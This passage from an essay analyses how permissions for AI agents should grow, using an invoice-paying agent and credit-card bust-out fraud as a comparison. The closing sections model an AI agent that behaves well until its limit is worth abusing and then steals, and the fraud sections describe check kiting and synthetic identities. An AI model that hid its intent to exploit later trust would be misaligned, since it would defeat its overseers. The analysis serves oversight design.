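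Tests can also include far more of the rare, dangerous cases than ordinary work does. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is forged. An agent that has correctly handled 3,000 invoices has seen only about three forgeries, so it might still fall for as many as 63% of forgeries. If the company instead tests the agent on 300 different forged invoices and it rejects them all, the upper bound on its chance of falling for a forgery is 1%. With one forgery per 1,000 invoices, the agent would then pay a forged invoice at most once in 100,000 invoices. It would take 83 years of ordinary work to demonstrate that rate. The result covers only forgeries, and it holds only as long as real forgeries resemble the ones in the test.

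## Setting the steps by which permissions grow

A company that knows roughly how often its agent makes mistakes still has to decide how much more to let it do, and when. Card lenders can calculate which sequence of limits earns the most, because they have years of data on what customers do after an increase. Operators of AI agents have no comparable data, so the published schemes for promoting agents use thresholds that their designers chose by judgment, and none includes a test of its promotion rule.

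### The choices in a promotion rule

The simplest approach is to review an agent's permissions every month. This gives slow errors time to surface, but an agent that paid three invoices that month would be considered for more permissions alongside one that paid 300. Holding the review after a set number of payments ties its timing to the amount of evidence, as long as the count leaves out payments too recent to judge.

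Small steps limit the damage from a mistaken promotion. They also require more reviews, and a manager who has signed thirty routine increases may sign the next without reading it. Large steps are rarer, so the company can test the agent properly before each one. After a promotion, the company needs time to see how the agent handles the new limit. For the invoice agent, that means the time it needs to handle enough payments of the new size, plus at least ten working days for errors to surface.

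The three most detailed schemes all require a person to approve an increase in an agent's permissions, much as European lenders now need a customer's agreement to raise a credit limit. Software could approve increases on its own and would apply the same standard every time, but a person can notice things the agent's record leaves out, such as that the record comes from a quiet season or that the company is about to change suppliers.

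### Levels of freedom

A promotion can raise a dollar limit, or it can change how closely people supervise the agent. Weber and Taneja and Larsen and Moghaddam both take the second approach and give the agent a separate level for each skill. Their levels are similar:

| What the agent may do | Weber and Taneja | Larsen and Moghaddam |
|---|---|---|
| Watch people work | Observe-only | |
| Write drafts that have no effect | Sandbox | Shadow |
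| Act once a person approves | Draft | Assist |
| Act alone while people check a sample | | Autonomous-sampled |
| Act alone | Autonomous, with continuous monitoring | Full, with audits afterward |

The sampled level lets the company find out how the invoice agent performs alone while staff still check, say, 60 of its 300 monthly payments. Without this level, the agent would go straight from having a person approve every payment to having nobody approve any.

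Larsen and Moghaddam record each level in the skill's own file, in a field that no AI agent can change. Ordinary code checks the level whenever the agent tries to act, so an agent can't promote itself by claiming a higher one.

### Evidence for a promotion

To track how often people correct an agent, Weber and Taneja divide its work on a skill into windows of equal length and calculate a correction rate for each window *W*:

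ρ(*W*) = corrected outputs / all outputs in *W*

The agent moves up one level if it meets these conditions:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ is no higher than a fixed limit, τ.
- Enough of the outputs reach a minimum quality score, if the operator has a reliable way to score them.
- A person authorizes the promotion.

The move from observing to the sandbox needs only the authorization. For the later moves, suppose the company uses windows of 100 payments and sets τ at 2%. If staff correct six payments in the first window and four, three and one in the next three, the latest correction rate is 1%. That is below both the first window's 6% and τ, so a manager can promote the agent.

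The first condition works badly. An agent that has never needed a correction cannot improve on 0%, so under the formula it would stay at the same level forever. By luck alone, an agent with a steady error rate of 2% would also need fewer corrections than three windows earlier about 40% of the time. The fixed limit is more useful, although one correction in 100 payments is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

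Weber and Taneja tested how well their agent writes, using 40 to 60 prompts per comparison and a second AI model as the judge. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they gave the agent material on how one professional works. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and returned to 0.957 when the software switched to another way of producing answers. They measured only the drafts and didn't promote or demote anything in the test.

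A more elaborate rule comes from Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a work in progress and not an adopted standard. Sato gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, all starting at 0.5:

| Score | What it measures | Weight in the average | Half-life when idle |
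|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the actions the agent is confident about pass the permission checks | 30% | 60 days |
| Judgment | Whether the agent asks for human help at the right moments | 25% | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | How often the agent reaches its goal | 20% | 30 days |
| Precision | How rarely the agent has to undo its own actions | 15% | 30 days |
| Adaptability | Whether the agent adjusts after a refusal | 10% | 45 days |

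Precision, for example, is

1 − min(1, share of actions undone / 0.05)

An agent that undoes 1% of its actions scores 0.8, and one that undoes 5% or more scores zero.

Sato's system recommends a promotion only if every score reaches a threshold set by the operator, so a high average can't make up for one poor score. Each score must also be based on at least 20 sessions, no score may be declining, and the agent must have had no serious failure in the past 30 days. If a person then approves the promotion, the agent moves up one level, to a maximum of three. Operators cannot switch off the approval requirement.

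An idle agent's score moves halfway to 0.5 after one half-life without new evidence, so a judgment score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 in 45 days. The draft contradicts itself on scores below 0.5. One rule forbids any increase without new evidence, but another raises low scores toward 0.5, which would let an agent repair a bad record by doing nothing.

The larger problem is that some scores reward the wrong things. If the invoice agent confidently pays a forged bill from an approved supplier, the payment passes the permission check and completes the task, so the agent's self-assessment and effectiveness scores both rise. Its precision score falls only if somebody later finds the mistake and the agent has to undo it. An agent that urgently asks a person for help and gets no answer receives one of the worst possible scores for judgment, even though the failure was the person's. None of the scores depends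 on how much money is involved.

Twenty sessions is also a low threshold. If each invoice counts as a session, the agent reaches 20 in a day and a half, and after 20 payments without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 14%. Sato illustrates the rule with an invented booking agent, so the example doesn't test the rule. The booking agent has too few sessions for promotion after ten and moves from level two to level three after 30.

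Larsen and Moghaddam, whose scheme is also untested, don't specify how an agent's results should change its level. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, bases promotion on a fixed set of test cases. An agent earns a level for one class of task by meeting that level's standard on those cases, and loses it if it does badly on a later rerun, for example after a model upgrade. This suits the invoice agent because the company can replay old invoices at any time.

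### How the schemes lower permissions

Weber and Taneja demote an agent automatically if its correction rate rises above a set limit, or if its tasks become too unlike those it has seen before. To regain the permissions it lost, the agent has to meet all the conditions for promotion again. But once an agent acts alone, people stop reviewing every output and correct only the mistakes they happen to find, so the correction rate can fall even as the agent gets worse.

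Larsen and Moghaddam would let a simple program lower a skill's level after a severe decline. They also want companies to practice returning an agent to shadow level on the same day, with staff going back to their old tools.

Sato's system recommends cutting permissions by one level if any score falls below its threshold, if a serious failure occurs, or if a long idle period has lowered the average. Operators can let the software make the mildest cuts automatically, but more urgent ones always need a person's approval, which seems backward for an agent that handles money. Other rules can still end the agent's session at once, but if nobody invokes them, the invoice agent could keep paying bills at its old limit while the recommendation awaits approval.

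A rule that cuts permissions quickly can still miss a slow decline, as Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, found in a simulation. Their rule calculates

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

and assigns one of six levels. The agent rises one level after three readings in a row that are at least 0.05 above the top of its current band. If readiness drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent immediately falls to the level that matches its new score. The researchers compared this with a rule that needed three readings to move in either direction, using 100 simulated runs in which the agent's condition worsened for 20 readings.

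When the decline was sudden, the fast rule left the agent's level too high for an average of 0.8 of the 20 readings, and the slower rule for 9.8. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 readings, the fast rule left the level too high for 16 to 19 readings, and the slower rule for about 10. The fast rule responds only to sharp drops, so readiness can fall by any amount in small steps without triggering it. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a fixed floor for each level but did not test one. The simulation involved no real agent, but the flaw results from how the rule is defined.

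### Two schedules for the invoice agent

Suppose the company raises the invoice agent's limit after every clean month, starting from $100 a payment. It could double the limit each time or raise it by 10%. The agent makes 300 payments a month throughout. The company begins by expecting one error in 1,000 payments, and after *n* clean ones it expects one in 1,000 + *n*. The daily cap stays at $2,000 until the payment limit passes it, then rises to match. With doubling, the schedule looks like this:

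| Months | Payment limit | Clean payments so far | Expected loss on a payment at the limit | Exposure over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 0 | $0.10 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $200 | 300 | $0.15 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $400 | 600 | $0.25 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $800 | 900 | $0.42 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $1,600 | 1,200 | $0.73 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $3,200 | 1,500 | $1.28 | $32,000 |
| 6 | $6,400 | 1,800 | $2.29 | $64,000 |
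| 7 | $12,800 | 2,100 | $4.13 | $128,000 |
| 8 | $25,600 | 2,400 | $7.53 | $256,000 |
| 9 | $51,200 | 2,700 | $13.84 | $512,000 |

At 10% a month, the limit takes 66 months to pass $50,000:

| Months | Payment limit | Clean payments so far | Expected loss on a payment at the limit | Exposure over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $314 | 3,600 | $0.07 | $20,000 |
| 24 | $985 | 7,200 | $0.12 | $20,000 |
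| 36 | $3,091 | 10,800 | $0.26 | $31,000 |
| 48 | $9,702 | 14,400 | $0.63 | $97,000 |
| 60 | $30,448 | 18,000 | $1.60 | $304,000 |
| 66 | $53,941 | 19,800 | $2.59 | $539,000 |

The slower schedule yields seven times as many clean payments, and its expected loss per payment ends up less than a fifth of the faster schedule's. Exposure is about the same under both, because a good record doesn't limit what a fraudster could take. Using the earlier guess of a 1% chance of takeover each year, with a quarter of the money recovered, the expected annual loss from fraud rises from $150 to about $4,000 under either schedule.

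Both tables are too optimistic about large invoices, because nearly all of the clean payments are small. The company receives only about three invoices a month between $10,000 and $50,000. Under doubling, the agent could pay at most six of them before its limit reached $51,200. Six clean payments leave a 95% upper bound of 39% on its error rate for invoices of that size, or about $20,000 per $50,000 invoice. The slower schedule allows at most 51 such payments, which would lower the bound to 5.7%, or about $2,900, if all were clean.

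The slow schedule has another drawback. If the vendor updates the model every three months, the agent will have changed models about 20 times in 66 months, and most of its record will come from versions no longer in use.

The company could raise the agent's limit based on its record rather than on a schedule. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that errors cost no more than $10 per payment on average. By the rule of three, the agent needs 30 error-free payments for a $100 limit, 300 for $1,000 and 3,000 for $10,000, all for amounts close to that limit. It can practice on larger invoices while a person approves each one. A $50,000 limit would require 15,000 such payments, which would take more than 400 years at three a month. Replaying old invoices would help at the lower limits, but ten years of files contain only about 360 invoices of the largest size.

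### The pressure to promote early

A manager who widens an agent's permissions sees the saved work immediately. The losses may come much later or never, and someone else may have to deal with them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business users who let its coding agent work without asking for each approval complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though some of them may have been more productive to begin with. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest judging pilot projects mainly by how quickly an agent reaches full autonomy, checked against how often it gets worse or has to be rolled back. Judging managers on speed gives them a reason to approve wider permissions early.

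The best data on how people extend an agent's freedom come from the same product, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users come to trust the agent and move from approving each step to watching for trouble.

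That is plausible, but people who distrust the agent are unlikely to stay for 750 sessions, so the same survivorship bias that inflates average credit limits could explain part of the increase. Fatigue could explain some of it too. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A system that treated these approvals as evidence of trust would raise the agent's permissions because its reviewers were tired.

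Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks turned off. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that check, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, a sign-off from someone who approves dozens of requests a day is weak protection.

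*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. These reports don't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many people used it without an accident.

How much people delegate also depends on their skill. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction from a user who seemed expert at the task led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. An invoice agent whose limit was raised for good work under an experienced accountant may therefore need a lower limit when a new hire takes over.

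A company can resist the pressure by writing down its thresholds before the agent starts work, when nobody can yet cite a good month. It can also hold the manager who approves a promotion accountable for later losses.

### Limits that no record should raise

Some people would go further and fix an agent's permissions regardless of its record. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make part of this case in *Separating Capability from Permission*, drawing on their work at ExxonMobil. They grade each system on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. Capability sets the highest permission level a system could have, and the company chooses the actual level based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would be accountable.

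Two of their systems run one level below what they could technically handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this alone, but people supervise it because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It only gives advice, because its conclusions are hard to verify and nobody can undo the installation of the wrong equipment in a well. Even a hundred good recommendations would not make its conclusions easier to verify or a wrong installation reversible.

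Several of the promotion schemes also have fixed limits. Larsen and Moghaddam always require approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount. Shajari lets permissions expand or shrink with the evidence, but never beyond a ceiling that a person has declared. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, but users can get around this by leaving the mode that uses the check, which makes the limit weaker than one they can't remove.

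Fixed permissions have drawbacks too. Sato points out that a cautious operator will start a new agent with narrow permissions and may never widen them, however well the agent does. People who tire of the resulting permission requests may turn the checks off altogether. Fixed rules also depend on whoever writes them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, in an initial sample of 94 people, written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach by an agent than approving actions one at a time.

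Zheng and colleagues would also relax their own limits on a system as the company gets better at checking the system's work and reversing its mistakes. The invoice company could do this by holding large payments for two days while someone confirms them with the supplier. A wrong payment would then be easy to cancel, which is a better reason to raise the limit than another month without errors.

The company can combine the two approaches by dividing the work according to how much a mistake could cost and how easily someone could reverse it. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar, in which an agent has standing permissions based on its reputation for routine, reversible tasks, while its permissions for high-stakes tasks adapt to the risk. The invoice agent could gradually earn permission to pay invoices of up to $10,000, while a person approves every larger invoice and every change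 to a supplier's bank details.

Carefully reviewing three large invoices a month, at half an hour each, takes 18 hours a year. Letting the agent pay them would raise the company's exposure from about $100,000 to $500,000. If the earlier guess about fraud is right, it would also add about $3,000 a year to the company's expected loss, or about $167 for each hour saved, before counting the agent's own mistakes. A person is also much more likely to have time to read three requests a month than 300.

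## Bust-out fraud: good payment records built in order to steal

In bust-out fraud, a cardholder deliberately builds a clean payment record and then steals by spending the whole credit limit. Any rule that rewards a clean record also rewards this kind of thief. The fraud dates from the late 1980s, according to CU Times, a trade newspaper for credit unions. Lenders' experience with it shows how a growing limit performs against a borrower who is only pretending to be reliable.

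### Building the record

Some fraudsters use their own names, but many create a synthetic identity by combining real and made-up details, such as a child's Social Security number with a false name and birth date. A stolen number costs about $1 online. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains that the numbers typically belong to children, elderly people or homeless people, who seldom check their credit.

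The first application for credit usually fails because the invented person has no credit history. But the lender's inquiry leads a credit bureau to open a file, which other lenders take as evidence that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender, sometimes a high-risk one, approves an account.

The fraudster then makes small purchases and pays on time for months or years. The bank raises the limit, and other lenders open more accounts. Some fraudsters speed this up by piggybacking, which means paying a stranger with good credit to add the false identity to a card as an authorized user. Some of the stranger's credit history can then appear on the false identity's record. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection firm, estimated that fraudsters do this with nearly half of synthetic identities.

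The Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme* gives an invented example. A fraudster opens seven cards over a year, most with limits of about $5,000. After four years of paying on time and keeping her balances low, she has limits of about $35,000 on most of them. She then spends all the available credit within two weeks, mainly on furniture and clothes, and moves away.

### Spending the same limit twice

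The woman in the example also pays off each card with a check that will bounce, and spends the limit again before it does. This works because card issuers often restore a customer's credit when a payment arrives, without waiting for it to clear. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) illustrates the trick with a $20,000 limit:

| Step | Debt on the bank's books | Credit available | Taken so far |
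|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster spends the limit | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Fraudster "pays" $20,000 from a fake account | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Fraudster spends the limit again | $20,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| The payment bounces | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

In the earlier example, the bank lost $70,000 on each card, although the limit stayed at $35,000. The Federal Reserve puts the woman's total at $350,000, which is correct for five such cards. Seven would yield $490,000.

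False payments can exceed the debt. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America against Bahader Thiara*, a 2019 complaint, investigators describe a card in an invented name with $8,972 in charges and $19,372 in payments that later bounced. According to the department's *Glendale Man Sentenced to 7 Years in Federal Prison*, a California man who admitted restoring credit lines with bad payments, among other frauds, cost more than 20 banks a total of $4.9 million. He and his partners bought liquor, Rolex watches and cemetery plots, some of which they resold.

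If recent charges are accurate, the method still works. In September 2025, prosecutors accused five people of using bad checks to raise their credit limits at hardware stores and taking more than $20 million in goods (U.S. Department of Justice, *Five Individuals Charged in $20 Million Theft and Fraud Scheme*). The IRS's *Federal grand jury indicts Pittsford father and son* (2026) describes a smaller alleged scheme, with about 1,072 card applications and losses of $2.26 million, or roughly $2,100 per application.

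### The New Jersey ring

In February 2013, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people in one of the largest card frauds the Justice Department had ever prosecuted. The ring had created more than 7,000 false identities and used them to obtain over 25,000 credit cards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* describes three steps, which prosecutors called "make up," "pump up" and "run up."

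The ring invented people by forging identity documents and creating credit files. It received the cards at more than 1,800 houses, apartments and post office boxes. To improve the invented people's credit, it set up dozens of sham companies that reported false loan histories to the credit bureaus. Members also traded in "tradelines," the individual accounts that appear in a credit history. One admitted advertising on Craigslist for cardholders willing to add a stranger to their accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

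To run up the debt, the ring needed shops that would charge the cards without selling anything, so its sham companies obtained card terminals. When a payment processor closed one account for fraud, the ring applied for another under a new company name. Several jewelry stores in the Jersey City area also ran false sales and split the proceeds. Investigators traced $60 million through 169 bank accounts. Members withdrew much of it in cash and wired millions of dollars abroad, and one member kept about $70,000 in an oven.

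Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, or about $8,000 per card and $28,600 per invented person. Those averages are plausible for people with three or four cards each. Tahir Lodhi, whom prosecutors identified as the leader, pleaded guilty and received 80 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Sentenced*. By then, agents had seized more than $4 million in gold, about 2% of the losses. In January 2018, the last two of 22 defendants received prison sentences of six months and a year, according to the department's *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud*.

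Prosecutors called this a bust-out, but the ring faked much of its good history instead of earning it. In a later New Jersey case, closer to the patient version of the fraud, the conspirators kept cards in good standing long enough to make their false identities look creditworthy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Shahid Akhtar* (2019). A defendant allegedly made payments on one card in May and July 2018. Two weeks after the July payment, someone charged $1,250 to it at a sham company. Losses passed $2.5 million. Three of the four defendants had pleaded guilty by the time a grand jury indicted the fourth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Indicted in Credit Card 'Bust Out' Scheme*.

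### Buying or stealing a good record

A criminal can also take over a record that somebody else earned honestly. Visa described two ways this happens in 2003, as CU Times reported. In one, a cardholder in debt to a loan shark hands over their accounts to cancel the debt. The loan shark then busts out the cards or sells them to a ring that will. In the other, a ring pays people to open accounts and then takes control of them. Visa's example was a Virginia ring that allegedly took more than $5 million. It bought accounts for a fee, then made purchases and payments until each credit limit reached its maximum. In a variation, merchants ran false charges, kept 10% and passed 90% to the brokers who brought them the cards.

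Fraudsters sometimes exploit another person's good credit history without buying access to it. A 2008 indictment accused a California group of posing as Chase cardholders and asking the bank to add an authorized user to each account, which got the group new cards on those accounts, LAist reported. Other criminals specialize in building credit records for sale. The leader of one identity-theft ring admitted paying "build-up teams" to create credit histories for false identities he had sold, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

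When an account changes hands, its payment history can be entirely accurate but contain no information about the person now using the card. Ethereum's agent registry has the same weakness, because an owner can sell an agent's identity along with its reputation. An outsider who hijacks a trusted agent also benefits from its record, without having to buy it.

### How much lenders lose

Nobody has a reliable total for bust-out losses. A Mastercard executive once estimated them at about $800 million a year, mostly unreported, according to Digital Transactions' *Misclassifed Bust-Out Schemes*. The credit bureau TransUnion found about $1 billion a year in losses on bank cards in an internal analysis, cited in its *How to Prevent Bust-Out Fraud and Synthetic Identity Risk*. TransUnion sells software to detect bust-out fraud, so it gains if lenders think the problem is large.

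Some estimates are much higher. FICO's *Is Bust-Out Fraud Hiding as Bad Debt on Your Balance Sheet?* cites unnamed analysts who attribute 10 to 15% of banks' unsecured bad debt to bust-outs, or tens of billions of dollars a year. FICO also sells fraud-detection software. The consulting firm Auriemma estimated that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, or 20% of credit losses. That implies total credit losses of $30 billion, and 10 to 15% of that is only $3 billion to $4.5 billion. FICO's total is therefore too high for the United States alone, though it may cover banks worldwide.

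Estimates of the average loss differ just as widely. Auriemma's was $15,000 per synthetic identity. The fraud-detection firm FiVerity puts the average bust-out at $90,000, according to the Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud*. American Banker's *Survey* reports that TransUnion put lenders' exposure to suspected synthetic identities at $2.7 billion in the first half of 2025. This figure measures the credit those identities could use, not losses, and it includes car and personal loans. For bust-outs on US bank cards alone, about $1 billion a year is probably the best available guess.

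The uncertainty comes partly from bookkeeping, because a bust-out produces the same records as an honest customer who loses a job and can't pay. After the first missed payment, the bank records the account as 30, 60 and then 120 days late, sends it to collections, and writes it off when nobody pays. Collectors who can't find a synthetic borrower may decide that an investigation would cost more than it could recover.

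When a bank records the loss as bad debt rather than fraud, it has no reason to look for other accounts with the same address or Social Security number. Credit bureaus delete an ordinary delinquency after seven years, so the fraudster can then use the same invented person again.

### Why the score misses the fraud

A behavioral score measures how closely a customer resembles past customers who repaid, and the fraudster deliberately imitates them. Analysts make this problem worse by fitting the score to data that counts past fraudsters as good customers. If someone builds a good payment record for four years before busting out, a score that looks 12 months ahead counts the account as good on nearly every date in the first three years.

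TransUnion found that lenders had written off fewer than 30% of the accounts it suspected of being synthetic. The Federal Reserve infers that the rest were behaving normally for the time being, although some may have belonged to real people. ID Analytics estimated that models designed to detect ordinary identity theft missed 85 to 95% of likely synthetic applicants.

Lenders therefore look beyond payment history, starting with links between accounts. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) distinguishes hard links, such as a shared phone number or bank account, from soft links, such as a shared device or internet address. Hard links are more reliable, but careful fraudsters avoid them. In the 2019 New Jersey case, investigators linked a false identity to the internet address of an apartment complex where one defendant lived. Another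 defendant's photograph appeared on the false licenses used to rent four mailboxes.

Links can also cast suspicion on honest people. The earlier New Jersey ring had about four invented people per address, the size of an ordinary household. A 40-year-old with a six-month credit file may be invented, or may have just immigrated.

Lenders can also look at what a borrower buys, since a fraudster wants things that are easy to turn into money. In a Connecticut case, a man let a partner obtain 31 cards in his name, and someone used up nearly all the credit over a short period in January 2013. More than $59,000 was spent on cash advances, gift cards and precious metals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. FICO's *Key Considerations to Manage Bust-Out Fraud and Check Kiting* advises lenders to watch for a sudden jump in borrowing after steady repayment, and for large purchases soon after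 a limit increase. But honest borrowers in financial trouble also borrow heavily before they default, and by the time a lender can see the jump, much of the money may be gone.

Checking the source of payments works earlier, at least against the bounced-check trick. A bank can accept a suspicious payment but wait several days before restoring the credit. FICO designed two such policies for a mid-sized US bank, both with holds of up to five days:

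| Policy | Share of incoming payments held | Share of bad payment amounts avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 6.1% | 53.7% |

The aggressive policy holds more than four times as many payments to stop about twice as much bad money, and it still misses nearly half. These figures are the vendor's forecasts for its own product, not measured results. A hold also does not prevent the first round of spending, which was made possible by the fraudster's years of good behavior.

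### The policy as a set of instructions

Banks keep their exact rules for raising limits secret, but a fraudster can guess that the main ones are to pay on time, keep balances modest, and wait. Fraudsters can learn more precise rules by seeing how banks apply them. For example, many banks automatically settle disputed charges below a certain amount to save the cost of investigating. The Federal Reserve reports that fraudsters work out the amount and file claims just under it.

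Prompt payment is weak evidence of honesty when a thief plans this far ahead, because paying on time costs a thief no more than it costs an honest customer. The woman in the Federal Reserve's example kept everything she bought during her four good years, and those years added about $30,000 to most of her limits. Lenders need evidence that is more expensive to fake, but the New Jersey ring spent millions of dollars on addresses and credit reports, and that was still worthwhile for a $200 million fraud. Limits on individual cards didn't contain the loss because the ring could always apply for another card.

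Secrecy makes a policy harder to imitate but weakens promotion as an incentive. An operator can partly avoid this conflict by publishing the standard but not which payments it will check.

The invoice company could face a bust-out even if its agent is honest. A supplier could send genuine $90 invoices for a year, wait until the agent's limit reaches $10,000, and then bill $9,900 for goods it never ships. The supplier would be on the approved list, and both it and the agent would have spotless records. The company could stop this by requiring warehouse staff to confirm delivery before the agent pays any invoice above $1,000, provided it doesn't waive the check for suppliers with a good history.

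## Whether an agent would wait for a higher limit before misbehaving

A delivery check protects the company from a patient supplier, but the agent could also wait strategically, behaving well only until its limit is high enough to be worth abusing. Until then, its record would be as spotless as a reliable agent's. Economists have worked out when waiting is worthwhile, which depends heavily on how fast the limit grows. There is much less evidence on whether today's models would do it.

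### Why relationships start small

The economist Joel Sobel studied the problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), in which one party can't tell whether the other is a friend or an enemy. An enemy behaves well for a while so that it will be trusted with something worth betraying. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson describe Sobel's setting as a game in which a borrower builds credibility with a lender.

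*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) models two partners who choose how much to put at stake and can change the amount over time. Either may be the kind who will betray the other. In the best arrangements, the stakes start small and grow, and bad partners reveal themselves quickly. Two good partners can end up cooperating however suspicious they are at first, presumably because they can make the initial stakes as small as their suspicion requires.

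This result depends on both partners keeping to the schedule. In Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), partners can revise their plans as they learn about each other, and bad partners take longer to reveal themselves. This is probably because partners who have just passed a test want to skip ahead to large stakes, so a bad partner who expects this has a reason to pass. A manager who speeds up an agent's promotions after a few good months creates the same incentive.

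### When a bad agent strikes and when it waits

Suppose an agent intends to steal, and the limit in month *t* is *L(t)*. If it steals now, it gains *g* for each dollar of the limit and then permanently loses its access. Behaving well for another month costs it *c* per dollar but lets it steal next month at the new limit. It multiplies next month's gain by a discount factor, *d*, which is lower if the agent is impatient or if someone might catch or replace it before then.

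Value of striking now = *g* × *L(t)*

Value of waiting a month = *d* × *g* × *L(t+1)* − *c* × *L(t)*

Striking now is worth more if

*L(t+1)* / *L(t)* < (1 + *c*/*g*) / *d*

The invoice agent loses nothing by paying genuine invoices, so *c* is zero and the right-hand side is 1/*d*. With *d* = 0.9, this threshold is about 1.11. If the limit grows by 10% a month, its growth factor of 1.10 is just below the threshold, so the agent misbehaves immediately. If the limit doubles every month, the agent waits until it reaches its ceiling. A more patient agent, with *d* = 0.99, has a threshold of about 1.01 and waits in both cases.

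The rule looks only one month ahead, which is enough if the limit grows steadily. The company's exposure doesn't. Under both of the schedules it considered, the $2,000 daily cap holds the exposure at $20,000 for the first few months, whatever happens to the limit on each payment. An agent that knew the whole schedule would compare $20,000 now with the discounted value of waiting until the end:

| Growth in the payment limit | Exposure at the end | Value today if *d* = 0.9 | Value today if *d* = 0.99 |
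|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | $512,000 after 9 months | $198,000 | $468,000 |
| 10% a month | $539,000 after 66 months | $500 | $278,000 |

As before, only the impatient agent on the slow schedule prefers the $20,000. An agent does better by waiting if its *d* is above about 0.70 on the doubling schedule, or above about 0.95 on the slow one.

Nobody knows what *d* would be for an AI agent, but the operator can influence it. If the vendor replaces the model about every three months, at times the agent can't predict, the agent has only about a two-in-three chance of surviving each month. Its *d* is then at most 0.67, and it would misbehave at once even under doubling. This assumes that the agent doesn't care what its successor does. If the next version would pursue the same aims, the agent loses little by being replaced.

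An agent also has less reason to wait if behaving well costs it money. If good behavior cost the agent 20 cents for each dollar it could steal, the threshold at *d* = 0.9 would rise from 1.11 to 1.33, and the company could raise the limit by 30% a month without making it worthwhile to wait. But it is hard to see how the company could impose this cost only on bad agents.

### A clean record from an agent that waits

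Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its agent is waiting to steal. Call this prior suspicion *s*, and let *q* be the chance that a reliable agent produces a clean record. A waiting agent does exactly the same work, so it produces a clean record with the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after a clean record is

*s* × *q* / [*s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *q*] = *s*

The suspicion is still 2% after 300 or 3,000 payments. The record still helps estimate honest mistakes, but it contains no information about whether the agent is waiting.

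The suspicion can even rise. Suppose half of all honest agents make a mistake and lose their promotion, while agents waiting to steal are more careful and make none. Almost 4% of the agents that reach the top limit are then waiting to steal.

A clean record is much stronger evidence that an agent is honest if dishonest agents are impatient. If nine in ten of them would steal in the first month, one clean month lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the agent is dishonest from 2% to 0.2%. Raising the limit slowly therefore lets the company observe more payments and also means that an impatient dishonest agent would steal while the limit is low.

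The expected loss also depends on when the agent misbehaves. If the company sees a 2% chance that the agent is untrustworthy, one that misbehaves at the start costs the company an expected $400 (2% of $20,000), while one that waits until the end of the doubling schedule costs it $10,240. If the agent is patient, the size of the loss depends on the ceiling, regardless of how many months of good work came first.

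### Experiments with people

To test starting small, Andreoni and colleagues had students play a two-round game for money. In each round, a player could take some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The two rounds together were worth 10 tokens. If 4 were at stake in the first round, for example, a player could take 4 or give 12, and in the second round could take 6 or give 18. Two players who gave both times earned 30 tokens each, and two who took both times earned 10 each. In this example, a player who gave in the first round and took in the second earned 36 if the partner gave both times.

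Players earned most when about two-thirds of the stakes were in the second round. This was true both in an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), where a computer chose the split at random, and when players chose it themselves. Players had to learn to put more in the second round, and the share who typically did so rose from 36% in the first six of 20 games to 54% in the last six.

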